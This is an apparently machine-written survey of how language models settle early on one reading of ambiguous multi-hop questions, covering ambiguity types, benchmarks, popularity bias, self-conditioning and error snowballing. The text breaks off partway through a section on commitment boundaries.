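# Early commitment to one reading in multi-hop reasoning by language models

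## Multi-hop questions, ambiguity and early commitment

Answering a multi-hop question requires finding two or more facts in sequence, each later fact depending on an earlier one. Large language models usually work through these facts one at a time, often with the help of a search tool. The question's wording may allow more than one interpretation, or reading. Early commitment means settling on one reading at the first step, dropping the others and basing every later search and inference on that choice. This does no harm if the model picks the reading the asker intended. If it picks another, it can still produce a coherent answer with sources, so the mistake is hard to detect from the answer alone.

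### Hops, bridge entities and searches

Each hop in a multi-hop question consists of a sub-question and its answer. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops by chaining simple questions together. To answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", for example, one must first find the place of death. According to *ConRAG* (2026), the dataset joins two sub-questions only if the answer to the first is a named entity mentioned in the second, and the second cannot be answered without the first. A wrong answer at the first hop can therefore lead to wrong answers at later hops.

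The person, place or thing that links two hops is the bridge entity. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of some 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. To find the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, one must first work out that he is Thom Yorke, who is the bridge entity. Some questions in HotpotQA instead compare two things. Asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams requires two facts, but one can find them in either order, and a mistake about Jordan does not change what one looks up about Bryant. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues found that 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity before going on.

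Models commonly write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this text a chain of thought and defined it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". For example, a model asked which country produced the roller coaster Lost Gravity might write that Mack Rides built it, that Mack Rides is a German company, and that the answer is therefore Germany.

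A model may fail to recall who built the roller coaster Lost Gravity, or may recall it incorrectly. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by fetching relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method as a combination of two memories, the knowledge a model acquires in training and an external store it can search. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes retrieval more simply, as enriching the input with outside knowledge. For the roller coaster question, the system would fetch the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity and add it to the model's input.

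But that article does not mention the country. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, use the example to show why a single search is often not enough. The page with the answer is about Mack Rides, a name that does not appear in the question. They propose iterative retrieval, which alternates search and reasoning. The system searches with the question, the model writes one sentence of reasoning, and that sentence becomes the next search query. This repeats until the model states an answer or reaches a limit of eight steps. With GPT-3, the share of needed paragraphs found was 11 to 23 percentage points higher than with a single search on all four datasets tested.

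Many agents, meaning models that can use tools, follow a cycle like the one in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model alternates between a thought (a line of reasoning), an action (such as a search) and an observation (what the search returns). The full record of one run is called a trajectory. Yao and colleagues wrote some trajectories by hand as demonstrations for the model to imitate. One of them answers a question about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, which asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. The first steps establish that this area is the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" then returns a notice that the name covers two distinct regions. The next thought picks the one in the United States without giving a reason, and the search that follows yields 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Yao and colleagues also wrote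 a chain of thought for the same question, without searches, which goes straight to the American plains and never mentions the other region.

### The Mustang question

In the High Plains example, any run that searches for the bridge entity will encounter the ambiguity. Other ambiguities appear on only one of the possible paths. *MIRAGE* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the best-selling pickup sold by the maker of the 'Mustang'?"

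The first hop is to identify the maker of the Mustang. Most people will think of Ford, which makes the car, but Fender makes an electric guitar of the same name. If the model takes the Ford reading, the next hop is to find Ford's best-selling pickup, which is the F-Series truck. If it takes the Fender reading, a pickup is the device that turns the vibration of a guitar's strings into an electrical signal, and the answer is a single-coil pickup.

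A branch is the sequence of hops that follows from one reading. "Mustang" and "pickup" each have two senses, which gives four combinations, but only two branches make sense because Ford does not sell guitar pickups and Fender does not sell trucks. Once a model has chosen Ford, it therefore does not need to resolve "pickup". The musical sense becomes relevant only if the model keeps the guitar reading after the first hop. This is a latent ambiguity, meaning one that appears at a later hop only if the model keeps a particular reading of an earlier hop.

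Latent ambiguity limits how much a model can gain by checking each sub-question for double meanings. By the second hop, the sub-question has become "What is Ford's best-selling pickup?", which is clear. The two words also support each other, since "Mustang" suggests cars and "pickup" suggests trucks, so the Ford branch looks more convincing at every step. The Fender branch is just as coherent, so coherence within a branch is weak evidence that the asker meant it.

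### Three types of ambiguity

Both ambiguities in the Mustang question are semantic, meaning that a word or name has several senses or refers to several things. Park and colleagues describe a longer example, which asks for the largest annual event in the birthplace of the performer of "The Birds and the Bees". If the performer is Jewel Akens, who recorded the song in 1964, the birthplace is Houston and the event is the Houston Livestock Show and Rodeo. But more than one artist may have performed a song with that title. Choosing a different performer would normally change the birthplace and the event too, so the ambiguity affects all three hops.

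A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its grammar allows more than one reading. In the standard example, which Park and colleagues also use, "I saw the man with a telescope", either the speaker looked through the telescope or the man was carrying it. The same ambiguity occurs in the two-hop question "What is the birthplace of the man the astronomer saw with a telescope?" The first hop is to identify either a man the astronomer observed through a telescope or a man who had a telescope with him. The second hop is to find that man's birthplace, but the two readings may identify different men.

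The remaining type is constraint ambiguity, where the wording is narrower than what the asker needs. (An earlier version of the same work calls it "general" ambiguity.) Park and colleagues give the question "In which year did the city center host the Olympics?" Olympic venues are spread across a metropolitan area, so the asker probably wants to know when the city as a whole hosted the Games. A system that considers only the city centre never lists the venues elsewhere or matches them to a year. The narrow reading therefore removes hops from the plan, whereas a choice between semantic readings keeps the same hops and changes their content. For a system that has to decide what to search for, this has much the same effect as other ambiguity, even though the sentence arguably has one plain meaning and the doubt concerns the asker's purpose.

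Any type of ambiguity can be impossible to detect from the question alone. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to find every plausible answer to real search queries by reading Wikipedia. For example, the article on the first Harry Potter film gives two release dates, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November 2001 for the general release. When Min and colleagues sorted 100 ambiguous items by cause, unclear references to events (39%) were more common than unclear references to people or things (23%). A model that checks only for names shared by more than one person or thing will therefore miss many cases.

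### One intended reading or several valid ones

The harm from picking one reading depends on what the asker meant. Somebody planning a trip to the Caucasus who asks for the capital of Georgia means the country, so "Tbilisi" is right and "Atlanta" is wrong. When the context does not make the intended reading clear, the system can ask. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) takes this approach and provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarification question.

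In other cases, several readings are valid at once and the asker wants all of them covered. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which films the cast members of *City of God* went on to direct. Two films have that title. Cast members of the 2002 film directed *City of God: 10 Years Later* and *The Dead Girl's Feast*, while those of the 2011 film directed four others, including *Lucifer* and *Bro Daddy*. A model that considers only the 2002 film returns two of the six correct titles. Because nothing in its reply is false, a reader who does not know of the 2011 film has no way to notice that titles are missing. The ambiguous questions in this dataset have 3.3 branches on average.

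People often confuse these two cases, partly because the same wording can fit both. The Mustang question could come from somebody shopping for a truck or from a quiz that accepts both answers. A model that commits to one reading at once may guess correctly and earn full marks if the asker intends a single reading, but its answer will be incomplete if several readings are valid, however carefully it reasons. Tests of the two kinds therefore measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

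Some questions have several correct answers without being ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all acceptable answers to a question about where the Colosseum is. They propose a stricter test, under which a question is ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under one interpretation. Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict in this way as answers to a question about the capital of Georgia. Rome and Italy are compatible, so a model that answers "Italy" is vague but has not overlooked another interpretation.

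### How common such questions are

Min and colleagues found more than one plausible answer for over half of the Google queries they sampled, but that figure depends on how ambiguity is defined. Using a stricter test, Lee and colleagues reclassified 206 questions from the same dataset as unambiguous after earlier methods had flagged them. One was about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its competing answers were a peak, a state and a country.

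Park and colleagues provide the best available count of questions that are both ambiguous and multi-hop. They examined 2,085 queries from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Share of 2,085 user queries | Multi-hop | Not multi-hop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 13.3% | 48.4% | 61.7% |
| Not ambiguous | 17.7% | 20.6% | 38.3% |
| Total | 31.0% | 69.0% | 100% |

The paper's main text reports that 48.4% of queries are ambiguous and 17.7% are multi-hop, but these figures leave out queries that are both. The correct totals are 61.7% and 31.0%. About one query in eight is both ambiguous and multi-hop, which is enough to matter for any widely used system.

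Less expectedly, the table also shows that about 43% of the multi-hop queries are ambiguous, compared with 70% of the rest. Perhaps people who write longer, more structured questions also specify more of what they mean. Among multi-hop questions, though, more hops seem to go with more ambiguity. In samples of 1,000 each from MuSiQue, Park and colleagues counted an average of 2.44 hops in ambiguous questions and 2.07 in unambiguous ones. They do not explain how they labelled the chatbot queries, so the 43% and 70% figures are best taken as rough.

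Standard tests can miss the problem. Yang and colleagues required HotpotQA's question writers to use complete entity names, and they note that most of the questions are unambiguous as a result. A model can therefore score well on HotpotQA without choosing between different meanings of a name. To fill this gap, Park and colleagues built a benchmark of ambiguous multi-hop questions, which they later renamed MARCH.

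### Early and premature commitment

Early commitment means settling on one reading at the start of a task and following it from then on, whether or not it is right. Premature commitment is the harmful form, in which a model settles before seeing evidence that should have changed its choice, or keeps to the choice after seeing it. For example, a model that takes "Mustang" to mean the Ford has committed early, but this does no harm if the asker meant the Ford. Continuing with Ford alone would be premature if the asker had been talking about guitars, or if the first search returned Fender's Mustang alongside Ford's and the asker wanted every valid answer.

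Researchers define premature commitment slightly differently. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, reserve "premature" for early settling that "forecloses useful revision". *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of hard spatial puzzles, applies the label when a model opens with a provably incorrect move and builds on it for several more steps, even if it later backtracks. That rule suits puzzles because a checker can compare each move with the solution, but ambiguous questions often have no solution to check against. Judging whether a commitment to one reading was premature then requires searching the trajectory for evidence that pointed to another reading and examining how the model handled it.

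A run that settles early on one reading can still be right, because the most common reading of a phrase is usually the one people mean. A model also has to search for something first, and a sensible guess is a reasonable place to start. Mehta and Datta's experiments show that settling reveals little about whether the answer is correct. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. Every run was correct on 64 questions, and every run was wrong on 23. They also measured how similar the model's internal activations were across runs at the fourth step, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The average was 0.90 for questions the model mostly got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Most HotpotQA questions are unambiguous, so these runs were mainly settling on a way to proceed and only rarely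 on one reading over another. A model choosing between Ford and Fender would probably look just as settled either way, but this is an inference from their results.

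## Why a model settles on one reading

A language model can give some probability to several readings of a question but write only one. Park and colleagues observe that current models often interpret "Mustang" as the car and leave out the guitar. This happens partly because producing text forces a choice, and partly because models are biased toward the common reading. That bias can come from the training data, the search tool and later tuning.

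### From probabilities to one written choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. A decoding rule then selects one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the selected token to the text and repeats the process.

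Suppose a name in the question could refer to A or B. Continuations about A have a total probability of 0.8, and continuations about B have 0.2. Greedy decoding will almost always produce a continuation about A. Sampling will produce one about A in roughly four runs out of five and one about B in the rest. With either method, the finished sentence names A or B, not both.

When a model writes an intermediate answer based on reading A, the sentence is the same whether A had a probability of 0.8 or 0.999. The next step therefore starts from a statement about A that includes neither its probability nor the alternative reading, B. The model could still reconsider, because the question is still in the input, but nothing it has written gives it a reason to. If a system passes only the first answer to the next hop, the model can't return to the question.

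The probabilities may also be wrong to begin with. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that spread-out distributions are harder for networks to learn. In its analysis, storing a distribution spread evenly over *k* possible next tokens takes about *k* times as much capacity as storing one with a single possible token. "Ambiguity" in the title refers to this spread, not to the meaning of a sentence. A choice between two readings involves a small *k*, so this is probably a minor problem here.

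### What a later clue can change

Now suppose the second hop turns up a clue, such as a detail in a search result. The clue would appear with probability 0.1 if the asker meant A and 0.9 if the asker meant B. A model that has kept both readings can combine the clue with its starting probabilities using Bayes' rule:

P(B | clue) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Reading B is now the better answer, and the probability of reading A has fallen to about 0.31. A model that committed to A at the first hop still answers with A because it has no second reading to compare it with.

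On average, the clue appears in 26 of every 100 cases, and choosing B is right in 18 of them. The clue is absent in the other 74, and choosing A is right in 72 of them. A model that waits is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always picks A at the start. A model that samples its reading at the first hop and keeps to it is right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

The gain depends on the starting probabilities. B overtakes A only if the clue favours B more strongly than the starting odds favour A. Here the clue favours B by nine to one, and the starting odds favour A by only four to one. If A had started above 0.9, both models would have answered A despite the clue. It therefore matters how strong the initial preference is and whether it is justified.

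### Names that are common in the training data

Some meanings of a name appear far more often than others in a model's training data. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3. They chose 49 names that refer to both a company and something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings. To find each model's preferred reading, they asked it to group the names by what they had in common. They then asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as a founding year or a date of birth.

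The models chose the correct reading 85.4% of the time when it was their preferred one and 74.5% of the time when it was not. Stating the entity's type ("company Apple") raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. Missing knowledge does not explain the gap, because every model had learned both meanings.

The models' preferences roughly followed popularity on Wikipedia. The page for Boeing the company has nearly 1.5 times as many views as the page for its founder, and no model interpreted Boeing as a person when asked for Boeing's date of birth. Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation even when the prompt called Boeing a person. Models tended to get the date-of-birth question right for Tesla, Disney and Versace, where the person is more popular than the company.

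Page views are only a stand-in for how often a name appears in training data, which most developers do not release. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports their use. It counts mentions in pretraining data directly and finds that they correlate strongly with Wikipedia popularity. Models' estimates of popularity match the training counts more closely than they match Wikipedia popularity.

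Fame can also affect which answer a model chooses. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, turned 874 MuSiQue questions into multiple-choice items and varied how famous the wrong options were. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 65.1% when the three wrong options were chosen at random and 58.7% when all of them were more famous than the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Several smaller open models hardly changed, such as Llama-3-8B, which went from 44.9% to 45.5%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous wrong answers are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. For one model, they also report a correlation of −0.89 between choosing a famous option and being right, but the design inflates this figure because every mistake is a famous choice when all the wrong options are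 more famous than the right one.

### Search tools that return the common sense

A model with a search tool may never see the rarer reading. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called AmbER sets, built from names shared by several entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each of its roughly 80,000 queries contains enough information to identify the right entry. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" refers to a trombonist, not the president. For each name, the researchers compared queries about the entry with the most Wikipedia page views to queries about its less popular namesakes.

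The table shows how often four retrievers ranked the correct article first for the question-answering queries.

| Retriever | People: most popular | People: less popular | Other things: most popular | Other things: less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 49.2% | 22.2% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 24.9% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 69.5% | 49.3% |

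All four retrieval systems did better on queries about the most popular subject with a given name. TF-IDF only matches words, so a learned preference for famous names can't explain its gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have longer articles, which may raise their scores. DPR, which compares learned numerical representations of the query and the text, ranked a namesake's article above the correct one for 44.0% of queries about less popular subjects and 8.7% of queries about the most popular ones.

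On questions about things other than people, a question-answering model given the correct article directly scored 85.1 for the most popular entries and 81.8 for the others. Its scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4 when it had to rely on DPR's results, so most of the loss came from the retriever rather than from the model reading the articles. These systems date from 2021, and newer retrievers may have smaller gaps.

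A model may fail to keep the readings apart even when it is given every relevant document. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave five models questions about shared names, along with passages about each namesake. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-3.5 gave only the earlier dates, without specifying which Grundy. Llama2-7b combined the two men into one senator who served in both centuries, while GPT-4 gave a separate answer for each man by name.

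With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43%, and both did worse without the examples. All five models usually found the answer when they received one passage at a time, so the difficulty was handling several namesakes together. When Lee, Ye and Choi used a retriever to find the passages, its top five results included only 1.2 relevant passages on average, although the average question had 2.9 answers.

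### Tuning that narrows the first words

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much this tuning narrows the output. They used the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the entropy per token, where entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible tokens. Two equally likely options give a branching factor of 2, a split of 0.8 to 0.2 gives 1.65, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 1.06.

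Researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, before and after tuning, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction was largest at the start of the output, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 in some cases. Tuning had a larger effect than the other variables they compared, including model size and the amount of information in the prompt.

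More than one stage of tuning contributes to the drop in branching factor. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and training on preferences reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for training on example answers.

A split of roughly 95 to 5 between two options gives a branching factor of 1.2. If tuning sharpened a choice between readings this much, the clue in the worked example would no longer be enough to overturn A, and sampling again would seldom produce B. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that more random sampling affects tuned models less. It lowered accuracy on science questions by about 3% for the tuned Llama-3-70B and by 19% for the untuned version.

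Their measure counts tokens, though, so much of the early narrowing may only concern style. For example, a tuned model might be more likely to open with "Sure". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that tuning changes few tokens, that most of these are stylistic, and that the effect matters more at earlier positions. At most positions, the tuned model's most likely token was already among the untuned model's top five. Tuning may therefore narrow the wording of an answer without changing the odds between readings. Settling this would require comparing the probability of each reading before and after tuning, which neither paper does.

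### Whether models recognise ambiguity

A model might also commit to one reading because it does not detect a second. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early test, AmbiEnt, which has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Models had to rewrite the ambiguous sentence once for each meaning. Crowd workers judged GPT-4's rewrites correct 32% of the time, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own rewrites. Even 32% may overstate how well it detects ambiguity, since models sometimes added a clause that forced one meaning without identifying what was ambiguous.

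Later work suggests that models represent ambiguity better than their answers indicate. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested models on altered versions of ambiguous sentences. Most models struggled to identify the ambiguity, and some tended to answer yes regardless of the sentence. But linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could reliably distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones. This does not show that the models use that information when answering.

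Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous brings out some of this information. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked, yet when given the questions without being asked this, they answered directly over 95% of the time. Most also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 instead tended to call questions clear, and recognised at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved passages did not help models recognise ambiguity, and some did worse. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer.

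Newer models can identify some types of ambiguity well with enough guidance. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 identified two types of ambiguity in business tasks almost perfectly, but results for other types varied widely. The models were given a list of types and told that each task contained exactly three ambiguities, which is far more help than an ordinary question provides.

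Without such help, a model may settle on one reading before it can report the ambiguity. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) asked models to list every meaning of a database question, and they typically gave only the most straightforward ones. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) identifies a similar problem in a common check that has a model rephrase a question several times and looks for disagreement among the answers. The model must interpret the question before rephrasing it, so every version may carry the same reading.

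### The case for committing

If 80% of people who ask a question mean A, answering for A immediately gives most of them the answer they want. Lee, Ye and Choi similarly argue that when several people share a name and a question is much more likely to be about one of them, an answer about that person can be more useful than no answer.

Following one reading also takes fewer searches. For questions like those of Ji and colleagues, with just over three branches each, covering every reading could take about three times as many searches. The number of branches can grow quickly, since two readings at each of three hops allow up to eight. When the common reading starts with a probability above 0.9, the extra searches will rarely change the answer.

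This argument assumes that the model's preference matches what askers mean. Training data reflects what people write about, which may differ from what a particular group of users wants to know. The common reading is a sensible default when a question gives no hint, but the stronger objection is that the preference can persist when the question points to the rarer reading. Asking for Boeing's date of birth suggests a person, and asking which instrument Abe Lincoln plays suggests a musician, yet retrievers also fell back on the common reading when given such hints. In a small study by Chen and colleagues, people who saw three articles about namesakes picked the right one at least 97.9% of the time, while the best retriever reached 79.6% for questions about people and 74.1% for questions about other things.

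## How the first steps shape the rest of the reasoning

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to continue in line with its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Once a model has written "Ford makes the Mustang", it tends to use that statement as a premise for the later hops, even if its confidence in that reading was low when it chose it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write the probability of a complete chain of thought as a product. For a question *x*, steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and a final answer *y*:

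P(r₁, …, rₙ, y | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

The probability of the first step depends only on the question, while the probability of each later step also depends on the steps already written. A model that splits its probability between Ford and Fender may give the F-Series truck a probability near 1 once it has written "Ford", but that probability is conditional on Ford.

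The term self-conditioning comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). In its test, the model repeats an easy operation many times, looking up a number and adding it to a running total. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect persisted in the larger models. It disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, which has them reason before each reply. Hiding older turns also helped, but prompting the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Hiding old turns works in this test because the next sum needs only the latest total. In a multi-hop question, the next hop needs the bridge entity from the previous one, so a wrong bridge entity would stay in view.

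### Snowballing errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights linked two cities. They chose the questions so that justifying a wrong answer would require inventing a fact. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

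ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time, before any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. In a new session, ChatGPT identified as false 67% of the false claims it had used to support its wrong answers, and GPT-4 identified 87%, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of these claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models generated these claims because they fit the answer already given.

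Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt moved the answer to the end of the response and greatly reduced errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. When GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained snowballed errors about 95% of the time. In one chain, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had two, then planned a route using the flight that did not exist. Sampling more randomly did not help. Zhang and colleagues thought that beam search might, because it keeps several candidate texts at once, so a less likely opening can still be chosen later, but they could not test it on these models.

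Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in long factual answers from newer models. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model tested and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. To check whether this was only because some topics are harder, Chakrabarti looked at just the answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model was therefore more reliable in both cases, but its advantage was smaller after an unsupported claim.

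### Words that change the outcome

Sometimes one word determines the rest of an answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call this a forking token: replacing it with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they took a complete answer from GPT-3.5 and returned to each token in turn. They tried up to ten words that had a probability of at least 5% at that point, and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each. The outcome distribution at token *t* combines the results:

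oₜ = Σ P(w | text before t) × (distribution of final answers after w)

The sum runs over the possible words *w*. An abrupt, lasting change in oₜ marks a fork.

In one HotpotQA question, the first hop was to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and went on to name Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. From then on, nearly every completion ended with Mia Sara. The model then made a second error, stating that she had appeared in the film the question asked about. Its confidence in a final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to close to 100% at the last, so checking only the last token would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

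Only 32% of the HotpotQA questions had a detectable fork, and most of the forks came in the middle of the answer. Forks were detected in 63% of questions in a task that involves joining the last letters of several names, and in none of the simple coin-flip puzzles. An answer without a detectable fork can still involve early commitment, because if a model favours the Ford reading so strongly that "Fender" never reaches 5% probability, "Fender" is not tested.

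The original analysis used about a million tokens per answer. *Forking Fast* (2026) reduces that number by assuming that the outcome distribution stays fairly stable for long stretches, with sharp changes between them. Li and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in tasks with many steps. In a 50-step puzzle, 78.6% of a model's errors came from recalling the wrong name. The model contained signals for both the right and wrong continuations, and switching off a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) could often restore the right one.

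In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still switch to a different answer after writing a forking token. They used steering, which means altering a model's internal activations as it writes. They collected 500 runs of Llama-3.2-3B that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that ended elsewhere, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction to add during new runs. They began adding it at different points and counted how often the final answer switched to the chosen one, compared with runs without steering.

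In the main example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss at 25.75. The cost was 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Steering toward that answer worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", after which the success rate fell abruptly to nearly zero. Across four examples, steering success had an average correlation of 0.64 with the probability that the model would reach the target answer without steering. The model was already unsure on all four questions, so they provide little evidence about cases where it strongly favours one answer from the start.

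Zur and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome distribution partway through an answer. The prediction error was 0.11 with the model's own activations, 0.19 with activations from a different model reading the same text, and 0.85 when always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available from the text alone, but the model's own activations added some information about the likely outcome.

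### How much depends on the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied the first step directly. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, two models that reason at length before answering, on 60 questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Each model attempted every question 64 times. They defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach.

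They cut off each run after its first step and had the model answer immediately. If that answer was wrong, they classed the first step as incorrect. They compared this classification with the result of the full run, leaving out questions that a model always or never solved. Final accuracy was 40% lower on average after an incorrect first step. The drop was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest.

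This comparison can't show how much damage the first step causes, because a question that is hard at the start is usually hard later too. Sorting questions into three levels of difficulty only partly corrects for this. To test cause and effect, Liao and colleagues took a model's correct written solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and presented the remaining text as the model's first step. In a second version, they changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

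| Model | Final accuracy, correct first step | Final accuracy, altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Altering a number clearly caused these losses. But the planted text was a nearly finished solution, so it probably had more influence than an ordinary first step would.

Liao and colleagues' benchmark, LaBoR, is closer to normal use because its flawed first steps came from a model's own attempts. They generated 667 first steps on competition problems, then discarded those from which the 7-billion-parameter model could already give the right answer and those from which it or a 14-billion-parameter model later recovered. They kept one first step for each of the 53 remaining questions, placed it inside the reasoning of eight open models, and let each model continue.

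Seven models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with starting from the question alone, or about two to six of the 53 questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and had the highest score, 47.2%. These losses are much smaller than the 40% drop, even though Liao and colleagues had selected first steps that were hard to recover from. This may be partly because the questions were very difficult, which left the models less accuracy to lose. Still, the result suggests that the 40% figure overstates the effect of a bad start, and that some models can recover from one.

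Liao and colleagues also used first steps to save computation. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, which takes a lot of computation when each chain is long. Their method writes the first 512 tokens of 64 chains and scores them with a reward model, a separate model trained to judge reasoning. It finishes only the best 16 and takes a vote among them. Across four models, average accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of a vote among all 64 chains, and the number of tokens fell to 28% or 29% of the original. The 16 finished chains account for 25 percentage points of that, and the 48 discarded openings account for the rest.

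### When the answer stops changing

An influential first step does not mean that the model has already settled on an answer. To find when it settles, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer at once. They recorded *p*ᵢ, the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence *i*, using the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

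i* = the value of i that maximises (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

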